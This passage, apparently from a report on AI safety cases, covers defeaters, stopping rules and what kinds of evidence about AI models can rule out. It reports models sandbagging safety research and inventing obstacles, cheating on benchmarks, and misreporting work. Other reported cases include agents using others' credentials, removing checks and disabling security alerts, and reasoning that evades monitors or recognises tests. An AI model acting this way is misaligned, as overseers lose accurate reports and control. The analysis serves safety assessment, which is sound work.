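Exact defeaters also let an author use eliminative argumentation inside Assurance 2.0. The author attaches the defeater "the system is unsafe" to the top claim "the system is safe", breaks the defeater down into the reasons the system might be unsafe, and tries to refute each one. In classical logic, a system that is not unsafe is safe. Any one of the reasons would make the system unsafe, so Bloomfield and colleagues provide a second kind of decomposition, in which a single true subclaim makes the parent claim true.

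Their published rules do not quite deliver the result, because they leave the parent claim unsupported, rather than false, when every subclaim in such a decomposition is false. An author could show that the light has none of the listed faults, and the rules would still leave "the light is faulty" unsupported, and therefore "the light is OK" unsupported too. The step needs the premise that the list of faults is complete, and a rule that makes the parent false when all its subclaims are false. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that it can be legitimate to pass "false" upward when the subclaims are equivalent to the parent, but their tool does not do so because it cannot detect this equivalence from the wording. In practice, an author can manually mark a defeater as addressed.

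Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a positive argument for what they call a philosophical reason. They would rather establish that a system is safe than that it is not unsafe. They compare this to intuitionistic logic, which requires a direct construction of A and does not accept "not not A" as a proof of it. But they do not insist on a positive argument, because most safety arguments contain a step that lists hazards, and nobody can know that such a list is complete. At that step, they concede, the argument's author is really saying that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". The positive argument therefore contains an eliminative step, and both methods face the problem of completeness.

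Positive and eliminative arguments differ more in what the author has to supply. For a positive argument, the author has to explain why the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that an assurance case can only report such reasons, which must already have been part of the system's design. They add that finding reasons afterwards may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, because such systems lack the structure that could supply them. The argument for the coding assistant has this weakness: it has the form of a positive argument, but it rests entirely on observations of what the assistant did and doesn't explain why the assistant would be truthful. An eliminative argument could proceed without that explanation, but it would still need some reason to think the list of ways the assistant could misreport is complete, which is hard to find without knowing how the model works.

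Even those who favour positive arguments disagree about how much reviewers should see of the doubts that were raised. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar, who considers an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate". Some reviewers, however, want to know which objections the developer considered and how each was resolved. The tool can show or hide the refuted defeaters to suit either preference.

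### Indefeasibility as the stopping rule

Bloomfield and Rushby take their rule for deciding when an argument is finished from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Rushby explains it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck. An assurance reviewer would say that she should have considered whether the clock was working.

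A belief is indefeasible if no new information would lead someone to give it up. Rushby adds a more realistic version, that "we cannot imagine" any such information. Developers and assessors may stop when they are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. Some doubts may stay open, provided that people have examined and consciously accepted them. A doubt that people missed or ignored makes the case defeasible.

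Rushby defends this standard against the objection that nobody can meet it because nobody can know that they have thought of everything. He replies that its severity makes it valuable, and that authors can approach it systematically. When a step goes through the parts of a system, the author can check it against a definite list. Hazards have no such list, so the author adds a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. The evidence for the side-claim is the method the analysts used to find hazards, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked in the past.

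A related objection holds that real safety arguments are too complex and uncertain to be deductive. Rushby "emphatically" rejects this, because he thinks managing complexity and uncertainty is the whole purpose of an assurance case. Some philosophers of science go further and argue that even scientific laws hold only with an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless something unyielding encases part of it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on. Rushby's answer, as with hazards, is to state the conditions and provide evidence that they are sufficient.

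His replies move the uncertainty without reducing it. The analysts are just as likely to have missed something whether the argument goes inductively from "we have dealt with these hazards" to "the system is safe" or deductively, with the side-claim "these are all the hazards". The deductive version does have the advantage that somebody must write down the side-claim and find evidence for it. During development, Bloomfield and Rushby let an author complete a step with a placeholder side-claim, "something missing here", which stays unsupported as a reminder. In a finished case, they accept a step that is not fully deductive if the author declares the gap as a residual doubt and shows that the risk is small.

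How convincing the stopping rule is therefore depends on the evidence that the search for doubts was good. Analysts of aircraft and nuclear plants can point to decades of experience with their methods. There is a much shorter record of the ways a language model might misreport its work, so "we cannot imagine any" is a weaker reason to stop looking.

Another worry is that the rule encourages reviewers to raise far-fetched objections endlessly. Rushby thinks it discourages them. As a case nears completion, its record covers more of the credible objections, so the developer can dismiss a frivolous one by pointing to an earlier answer. This seems right for objections that resemble earlier ones. But someone must still judge whether a new, far-fetched objection is credible, and the developer has a stake in that judgment.

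### Whether refuting a doubt raises confidence

Goodenough and colleagues count each removed doubt as a gain in confidence, so removing one more doubt about the keypad would turn 4|6 into 5|6. In Assurance 2.0, refuting a defeater adds no confidence. A claim that was true becomes unsupported when someone attaches a defeater, and becomes true again when someone refutes it. Bloomfield and colleagues write that refuting a defeater leaves the original case "unscathed".

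A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a developer's confidence that the assistant meets its target is 0.90, and that a particular defeater D, which would make the claim false, has a probability of 0.04. The other 0.06 covers all the remaining ways in which the claim could be false. If the developer shows that D is false, its 0.04 drops out and

P(claim | D is false) = 0.90 / 0.96 = 0.9375.

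If the figure of 0.90 already took D into account, refuting D has raised confidence. But suppose nobody had thought of D, and the developer's confidence started at 0.9375. A reviewer then names D and gives it a probability of 0.04, which lowers confidence to 0.9375 × 0.96 = 0.90. Refuting D only brings it back to 0.9375.

Refuting a doubt can therefore either restore confidence or raise it, depending on whether the earlier confidence figure already allowed for that doubt, which is often hard to establish. A developer who says "90%" may have allowed vaguely for surprises without having D in mind, and refuting D would then partly restore confidence and partly raise it. A developer who wants credit for refuting a doubt should record the doubt and estimate its probability before investigating it.

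The size of the change also depends on how thoroughly the developer rules out the doubt and on what kind of doubt it is. If an investigation only reduces the probability of D from 0.04 to 0.01, confidence rises from 0.90 to about 0.928. Refuting an undercutting defeater usually raises confidence less than refuting one that would falsify the claim. If the claim would still have a 50% chance of being true when D is true, refuting D completely raises confidence from 0.90 to (0.90 − 0.02) / 0.96, or about 0.917.

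The calculation does not account for what a newly found defeater suggests about how thoroughly the developer searched for doubts. A reviewer who finds a serious defeater that the developer overlooked has some reason to suspect that the developer overlooked others, so confidence may stay below 0.9375 even after a complete refutation. If capable critics search for a long time and raise only doubts that the developer has already answered, their search is a reason for more confidence, although no single refutation justifies the increase.

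## Searching for defeaters and deciding when to stop

Elimination addresses only doubts that somebody has thought of, so reviewers need to know who looked for doubts, how they looked, why they stopped and how the developer resolved each one.

### Who should do the searching

A developer writing a safety case for its own model usually hopes to show that the model is safe. Psychologists call reasoning towards a desired conclusion goal-oriented, and distinguish it from reasoning that aims at an accurate judgement. Barrett and colleagues expect goal-oriented reasoning to distort AI safety cases. For instance, a developer who wants to show that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks might test it on substitute tasks that are unlikely to bring out the dangerous ability.

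They do not ask developers to become impartial. They would rather divide the work as a court does, where the defence lawyer argues for innocence and the prosecutor for guilt, and their opposite biases largely cancel out. In their procedure, the search widens in four steps:

1. The developer assembles a team from different professions. For a case about cyberattacks, it should include at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and AI specialists.
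2. The team regularly attacks its own argument. It can use checklists, doubts suggested by language models, and "pre-mortems", in which members imagine that the case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was.
3. The organisation appoints internal challengers, who know the subject but had no direct part in building the case.
4. Outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers look for further doubts.

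The team revises the case after each round of criticism and registers whatever it cannot readily resolve as a residual doubt.

The evidence that outsiders help is mostly anecdotal. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved in challenging that safety case attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

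The comparison with a court also has limits. A prosecutor can compel witnesses to appear, but an outside challenger usually sees only what the developer chooses to show. Someone who receives only the finished case for the coding assistant can criticise its reasoning but is unlikely to discover that the logging software had dropped some actions. Giving the two sides opposite motives may cancel out their biases, but it does not provide information that both lack.

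### Checklists of known doubts

For the second step, Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist, written for the claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Its questions cover fallacious reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases, with an example for each question. In the example for circular reasoning, a team cites a test as proof that the model lacks an ability, then notices that the test was built on the assumption that AI systems lack it. In the example for confirmation bias, the team realises that the task it chose is unusually difficult and replaces it with an easier one, because a model that fails a very hard task may still be able to do something simpler but harmful.

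Questions like these direct the author to a particular place in the argument, but others on the list are too general. For example, an author can truthfully answer yes to "Have you acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable?" without finding any doubts.

A checklist can also come from past cases. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched twenty years of literature for published safety arguments that included defeaters. They ended up with only six arguments, including their own for small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories. One category covers logical fallacies. Another covers differences between assumed and actual operating conditions. For example, a claim that a drone's battery will last the flight may be wrong because the pilot miscalculated the flight time or the wind is stronger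 than forecast. A third covers the validity of evidence. The tests that set the drone's maximum wind speed, for instance, may have left out turbulent wind.

Gohar and colleagues offer the taxonomy as a checklist for developers and reviewers, but warn that a list based on existing literature may reinforce familiar patterns and lead people to overlook new risks. This warning matters for AI because a list drawn from six arguments about physical systems is unlikely to prompt anyone to ask whether the coding assistant recognises when it is being tested.

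### Which doubt to investigate first

A thorough search produces more doubts than a team can investigate at once. Assurance 2.0 requires the team to resolve or openly accept every doubt, so in principle the order of investigation affects only how quickly the team finishes. But if the team runs out of time, the order also determines which doubts it investigates at all.

Barrett and colleagues would start with doubts about steps of reasoning, because these may break the argument's logic. Next come doubts that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they turned out to be true, since such changes can make earlier work useless. The team ranks the remaining doubts by a score:

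priority = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort).

The probability is the team's estimate of how likely investigation is to sustain the doubt. The impact is how much refuting the doubt would raise confidence in the top claim, and the effort is a rough judgement of the work involved. All three lie between 0 and 1, and the team sets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance.

They illustrate the score with the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. One doubt is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for many weeks. With all weights set to 1 and invented values for the rest, this doubt scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. Another doubt is that managers under pressure to keep the model online might not follow the shutdown procedure, which scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The team should investigate the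 doubt about detection first because it has the higher score.

The formula can give odd results because it adds probability to impact. A doubt with a 90% chance of being sustained, no impact and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5 and come before both of these, although resolving it would make no difference to confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues notice that probability far outweighs impact in their example and recommend trying different weights, but the problem remains as long as the two are added. The definition of impact is also awkward, because it measures the gain from refuting a doubt, and the team is least likely to refute the doubts with the highest probabilities. Multiplying the probability by the damage that a sustained doubt would do to the case would give a more sensible ranking.

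Dividing by effort also favours doubts that are quick to investigate. The coding assistant's developer could check in an afternoon whether the graders missed any false reports, but finding out whether the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test might take months. The rule about reasoning steps would still put the doubt about test recognition first, because that doubt challenges the inference from tests to real use.

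### Language models as searchers

People overlook doubts, and searching for them takes experts' time, so several research groups have tried using language models to find them. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) asked one of OpenAI's models 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Eight were about the structure of an argument and seven were about the meaning of its elements. For the other seven, the model had to produce something, such as a claim and a rebutting defeater for it. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40.

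The score shows that the model had learned the notation. It could invent both a claim and a matching doubt, which is much easier than finding what is wrong with someone else's argument. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Lehman (2025) add that the answers to such quizzes are in online manuals.

Graydon and Lehman describe an experiment in which a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors compared the results with the defeaters in an existing case and rated each as a complete match, a partial match or no match. The experimenters reported that the model had completely identified more than half of the defeaters. But the examples in such experiments came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read.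 Scoring against an existing list also gives no credit for good defeaters missing from the list, and finding those is the main reason to use a second searcher.

A better test is whether the people responsible for a case learn anything from the defeaters a model generates. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) generated 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, covering a car's adaptive cruise control and the collider's protection system. The cases' developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reports that about 52% of the generated defeaters were concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% were beyond repair, for example irrelevant or incoherent. Viger also reports a separate study in which eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases and adopted about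 32% of the model's suggestions. Around 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from the practitioners and around 30% only from the model.

These results are good evidence that a model can add to a human search. They are weaker evidence that using one makes a system safer, because a practitioner may adopt a doubt that seems reasonable but turns out to be groundless. Viger argues that this risk is small because a hallucinated defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence, and so leads at worst to excessive caution. That holds for a single doubt, but an author could pad the case with groundless doubts because they are easy to refute.

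Experts also disagree about which of the model's defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed two reviewers' ratings of the 171 defeaters. The reviewers had given each defeater separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it explained what was wrong, where and why. One defeater for the collider was that the case relied entirely on a single system to detect beam loss. It got full marks for what and where, but only 1 for why, because its explanation was just an assumption that the system might fail.

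For the "why" of the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same mark in 42 cases out of 75, or 56%. Both gave mostly top marks, so chance alone would have produced agreement in about 57%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here it was −0.024, and the highest value for any part of either case was 0.442. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most marks are the same, but 56% agreement is still poor on a three-point scale.

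In response, Rohlinger and colleagues automated the assessment by training classifiers on defeaters that the two reviewers had marked alike. They report an average F1 score of 0.84. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a classifier's labels are correct with how many of the correct labels it finds.) The classifiers could save time in sorting suggestions. However, a high score means only that their marks match the reviewers', and a clearly worded defeater can still be groundless. The training data also leaves out the defeaters the reviewers disagreed about, which are the kind reviewers need the most help with.

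Graydon and Lehman reviewed fourteen works on language models and assurance arguments, six of which proposed using models to generate defeaters. They concluded that the studies had not demonstrated efficacy, and found no evidence of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field. The figures above come from models of 2023 and 2024, so a current model might well do better, but their objections to how the experiments were designed would still apply. They also point out that supervising a model's output is a different task from searching for defeaters, that nobody knows how well people do it, and that it may tempt people to skip the thinking. They suggest that researchers compare the models with a simpler alternative, giving people a checklist of common defeaters.

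In their review, Graydon and Lehman ask whether searching for defeaters replaces ordinary safety analysis or adds to it, and whether it is worth the effort. Some published defeaters are just failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which an ordinary safety analysis would already list. To find out, researchers could give several teams the same system and the same amount of time, have half build eliminative cases and half build ordinary ones, and count the real flaws each team finds. No such controlled comparison has come to light.

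### Whether a search can be complete

The main objection to any such search is that nobody can show the list of doubts is complete. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, an early proposal to use models in the search, acknowledges this. Concluding that no doubts remain because nobody has found any is close to arguing from ignorance, a fallacy in Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy. Their example is inferring that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault.

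Finding nothing can still be evidence if the search would probably have found something. Suppose there is an even chance that the case for the coding assistant contains a serious flaw, and that the searchers raise no false alarms. If they would find such a flaw 80% of the time and they find nothing, the chance that there is one falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If a search would find an existing defeater only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to only about 44%. A much more effective search might produce the same list of refuted doubts, so a reviewer has to estimate how likely the search was to succeed before judging how much confidence it justifies. Past cases allow a rough estimate for familiar kinds of system, but for a new kind reviewers have to rely on less direct signs.

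One such sign is that the searchers differed from one another. A doubt that engineers overlook may be obvious to a security expert or a user, and Viger's figures suggest that people and language models overlook different things. But searchers from different professions may still draw on the same knowledge. If little research exists on why models misreport their work, a developer's staff, the outside reviewers and the language model they consult may all be relying on the same few papers.

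A search that stops turning up new doubts is also encouraging. Reviewers can estimate how many doubts remain with a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 doubts about the assistant and another, working separately, finds 15, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team found 60% of the first team's doubts. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 15 doubts are 60% of the total, which makes the total 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing.

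The estimate depends on the two searches being independent and on every doubt being about equally easy to find. If neither team can see the logs from long sessions, both will miss any doubts that can be found only by reading those logs, and the overlap between their lists will not reflect the omission. Searchers may also stop finding new doubts because they have exhausted their method, as the engineers at BlackBerry QNX discovered when they changed the way they asked their questions. A run of searches that find nothing new is therefore more convincing if the searchers changed their method during it.

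Reviewers can also gain some assurance from established lists of objections to common kinds of inference. The philosopher Douglas Walton studied how argumentation schemes, which are standard patterns of reasoning, help people find objections to an argument, and he set out a four-step method for finding them. For an argument from expert opinion, for instance, one question is whether the expert's field is the right one. An author can go through the questions for each kind of inference in the case and show that none was skipped. But the lists contain only questions that someone has already thought of, usually after an argument of that kind went wrong. Inferring how a language model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests is a recent kind of inference, so there has been less time for public failures to reveal which questions to ask.

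### When to stop, and signs of a poor search

None of this gives a rule for when to stop searching for defeaters. Assurance 2.0's indefeasibility standard leaves the decision to the judgement of developers and assessors, and *Defeater Cards* mentions formal completeness criteria only as possible future work.

A developer can at least write down its conditions for stopping before the search begins. For the coding assistant, it might require that an outside group has searched by a method the developer had not used and found nothing that would change the decision. The group would need access to the logs and permission to run its own sessions. This condition would make it harder for the developer to declare the search finished because the launch date had arrived, though it would not prove the list of defeaters complete. The developer should also state what would reopen the search, such as a new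 version of the model or a new tool that the assistant can use.

Outsiders can judge a search for defeaters only if the people who did it kept a record. *Defeater Cards* proposes a standard form for each defeater, based on sixteen documentation criteria drawn from 46 papers. The form has sections for what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it arises, and how the developer is dealing with it. One completed card concerns the claim that a drone reliably detects nearby aircraft and other hazards. The argument assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, but when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies their shared errors. The card also records that analysts noticed the problem in simulated trials and confirmed it in real flights, which helps a reviewer distinguish it from a purely theoretical worry. The format has had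 only two case studies so far, and nobody has tested whether it helps reviewers.

A long list of doubts in such a record is a warning sign if the developer has refuted every one. If a hundred independent doubts each had even a 5% chance of being sustained, the developer would refute them all only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). Real searches tend to find something, as the one on CERN's collider did. A perfect record suggests that the developer picked doubts that were easy to answer or judged the answers too generously. But the developer may instead have fixed every problem the search revealed and then removed those doubts from the final version, so the record should keep sustained doubts after the repair, along with the change each one prompted.

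The absence of outsiders is another warning sign, especially when the people who raised the doubts also decided whether the answers were good enough. Vague defeaters are also a warning sign. *Defeater Cards* describes published defeaters that amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", which is easy to dismiss because it gives nobody anything specific to investigate.

These signs stop being useful once developers learn to imitate a good search. *Defeater Cards* uses the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including doubts to make a case look robust. A developer could let a few harmless doubts stand to avoid a suspiciously perfect record, or hire outsiders and give them little to examine. *Defeater Cards* admits that filling in the form does not prevent this. It suggests third-party assessment and drawing doubts automatically from logs and failure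 histories, which would give the author less control over which doubts are included.

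## What each kind of evidence about an AI model can rule out

Once reviewers have a list of doubts, the developer needs evidence that could remove them. No single kind of evidence about an AI model, from test scores to expert opinion, addresses every doubt. For example, a hundred truthful answers in short tests weaken the doubt that the coding assistant often misreports short tasks, but they are irrelevant to whether its logs are complete.

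### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do. Low scores support an inability argument, which holds that a model cannot cause some harm even without safeguards. They can rule out the possibility that the model would succeed if somebody seriously tried to get it to. High scores do not support a claim about honesty, since an assistant that can check its own work may still misreport it.

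A faulty test makes its scores less reliable as evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called a widely used set of programming tasks "increasingly contaminated", meaning that test material had leaked into models' training data, and recommended a successor called SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. Many were too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the software projects' history.

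Copied solutions make a model look more able than it is, which does little to weaken an argument that the model lacks an ability, but broken tasks can make it look less able. If 30% of the tasks reject correct answers, a model that solves every sound task scores 70%, and a developer who treats any score below 75% as proof of inability would wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. People can remove this doubt by auditing the tasks, starting with those that every model fails.

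Cheating distorts scores too. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but R&D World reports a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for that figure, because several of the longest tasks had no data left. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

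A developer who wants to argue that a model lacks a capability can't simply use the lower figure of 11.3 hours. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show that it would have failed without cheating, and finding the loophole may take skill. The developer could close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Until then, they have to allow that the higher figure may be closer to the truth.

Even a genuine low score may not show that a model lacks an ability, if the testers did not get the model's best work. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues give two possible causes in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The testers may have put too little effort into prompts, tools and further training, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call **sandbagging**. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of that time could sandbag.

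OpenAI has since found something close to it in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On safety research, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggests that the model may find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly. The motive hardly matters for a capability test, because the score understates the model's ability whether or not the underperformance was strategic.

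Goemans and colleagues propose addressing the doubt about sandbagging by training the model further on worked solutions. They think a model could resist this training only after a sudden jump in ability. The check can fail if the worked solutions are poor or the training does not carry over to new tasks. Astra's results suggest another check that takes less work, which is to describe the same task in several ways and compare the scores.

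### Behavioural tests and models that recognise them

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether a model bypasses restrictions, takes destructive actions, or conceals obstacles that kept it from finishing a task. Such tests can remove the doubt that a model often makes a known mistake in the situations tested, and they can reveal when a new version is worse. In documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, which the developer of the coding assistant would want to know.

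The main undercutting defeater is **evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, though the obvious worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was measuring.

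In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose shifted performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. A model's belief about the purpose of a test therefore seems to matter more than whether it knows it is being tested.

A smaller experiment with an Anthropic model fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". That sentence told the model both that it was being tested and what the test was for. The same sentence only reduced the previous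 version's cheating from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment, but the effect is large and in the direction people usually fear.

A developer can measure how much evaluation awareness changes a model's test results, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but cannot correct for it by assuming that tests always make a model look better than it is, or that they never do. OpenAI notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But a test can rank two models correctly while getting both of their misreporting rates wrong, and the claim that the coding assistant misreports less than 5% of the time depends on the rate.

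Developers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has another model continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, a separate language model simulates their responses from the recorded session. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the environment is artificial, and newer models may notice signs that earlier ones missed. Developers therefore have to rule out test recognition again for each new model.

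### Adversarial testing

Ordinary tests repeat fixed situations, whereas adversarial testers search for situations in which the model fails. OpenAI uses AI agents as adversarial testers, which change the task, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

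If testers find one case of a model doing something, that rebuts the claim that the model never does it, but it is weak evidence of how often the model does it, because the testers were looking for unusual situations. If capable testers search and find no failures, that can remove the doubt that failures are easy to provoke. A developer could check the testers' ability by secretly training a copy of the model to misreport in certain sessions and seeing whether the testers discover it.

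*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's safety policy, argues that attacking a model and observing its behaviour cannot produce strong evidence that it is not **scheming** (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). A scheming model might behave well until it had a real opportunity to pursue those goals. This objection is sound for models that can tell a real opportunity from a staged one. It is weaker when the concern is the more ordinary one that an assistant claims success because it is careless or because its training rewarded confident reports, since such an assistant has no reason to wait for a real opportunity.

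### The model's internals

Researchers can also examine the numerical activity inside a running model to look for states that its output does not reveal. These studies bear on a claim about behaviour mainly by answering doubts about other evidence, such as whether the model recognised the tests without its output showing this.

Anthropic has used the method for this purpose on Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

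The figure indicates that the doubt about test recognition is serious, but cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody knows how to adjust the test results.

The readings have their own defeaters. A signal that researchers label "awareness of a test" might track something else, such as unusual wording, which would undermine the evidence. The absence of a signal might mean only that the tools cannot detect the awareness. Researchers can address the first doubt by trying the readings on sessions where they already know whether the model was aware of a test, and by altering the suspected state and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. The second doubt is harder to remove because researchers would need examples of awareness that the model does not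 express in any other way.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out a "chain of thought", a text in which they work through the task before acting. If the coding assistant wrote that it had not run the tests and would say that they had passed, that would be enough evidence of deception. If the text contains no such plans, it can rule out the possibility that the model openly plans to misreport.

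The defeater is that a model may misreport without writing a plan to do so. In most of the sessions in which GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the sessions. The reasoning usually contained a fainter sign, according to thezvi, such as a brief expression of ethical doubt. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Reasoning that looks clean therefore removes less doubt about GPT-6.2 Astra than about the earlier model.

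Developers can weaken this evidence by accident. If an automated grader sees the reasoning and penalises bad plans, the model may learn to leave the plans out while still acting on them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines would keep graders from seeing the reasoning to prevent this. To check how informative the reasoning still is, a developer can collect sessions where the assistant is known to have misreported and count how often the reasoning revealed this. If it rarely did, clean reasoning in other sessions is only weak evidence that the assistant reported accurately.

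### Training records

Training records can help explain why a finished model behaved as it did in a test. They include the training data, the instructions to graders, the rewards and the model's behaviour at each stage. They can be used to check the claim that training did not teach the behaviour in question. For the coding assistant, they could rule out the possibility that graders rewarded reports of success without checking whether the work had been done.

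The records may be incomplete, which would undermine them as evidence. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants its training process to identify every later use of a misaligned model, for instance in generating data or grading other models, so that staff can remove the effects. Without such tracing, a developer might find no problems in the assistant's own records and not know that a dishonest older model wrote part of its training data. The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can change them.

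Even complete training records leave an undercutting doubt, because a model can acquire a habit that nobody rewarded directly, and a grader can mistakenly reward false reports as true. An auditor can look for grading mistakes by checking a sample of highly rewarded reports against what the model did. Looking for habits that weren't directly rewarded requires evidence about the finished model, so good training records cannot replace tests.

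### Operating and incident records

Records of real use have a great advantage over tests because the model has no test to recognise. They can rule out the possibility that a model often misbehaves in its actual work, and they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them.

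OpenAI lists several limits to this evidence. Monitors may miss misbehaviour, which undermines the record. Other limits undercut the inference even when the record is accurate. When a safeguard blocks an action, the record does not show what the model would have done next. Rare failures may take a long time to appear. The company's own researchers also use a model differently from outside customers, and before release there is no record of customer use.

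OpenAI's researchers, not its monitors, first noticed Astra's underperformance on safety research. A lack of alerts is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong until somebody has measured what the monitor detects. The coding assistant's developer could insert false reports into a sample of real logs and count how many the auditors find.

False reports are easy to miss even when someone is checking for them. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a separate benchmark, a grader flagged a few runs as cheating. The model's account of its work was so plausible that the grader at first seemed to be wrong. On closer reading, the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, enough to change what the solution did.

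### Expert judgement

Expert judgement rarely settles a claim about a model by itself. Authors use it to connect what was measured to what matters, for example by judging whether a test resembles real work. Goemans and colleagues rely on experts to choose which kinds of attack to test, to judge whether the test tasks predict success at real attacks, and to estimate how well people of different skill levels would do on those tasks. Sound judgement can remove the doubt that a test omits something specialists consider essential.

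Experts can lack information, however, or have a stake in the answer. They can also reach different conclusions about the same model. thezvi notes that OpenAI's own tests of biological risk showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while two outside assessors, Sequitur Research and SecureBio, found large improvements and a mix of improvements and regressions, respectively. The three may have measured different things. Until someone finds out whether they did, the developer should not quote whichever assessment is most favourable.

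One way to test experts' judgement is to ask them to predict results they have not seen. If they cannot predict how the coding assistant's behaviour will change from short sessions to long ones, their opinion that the tests are representative deserves little weight.

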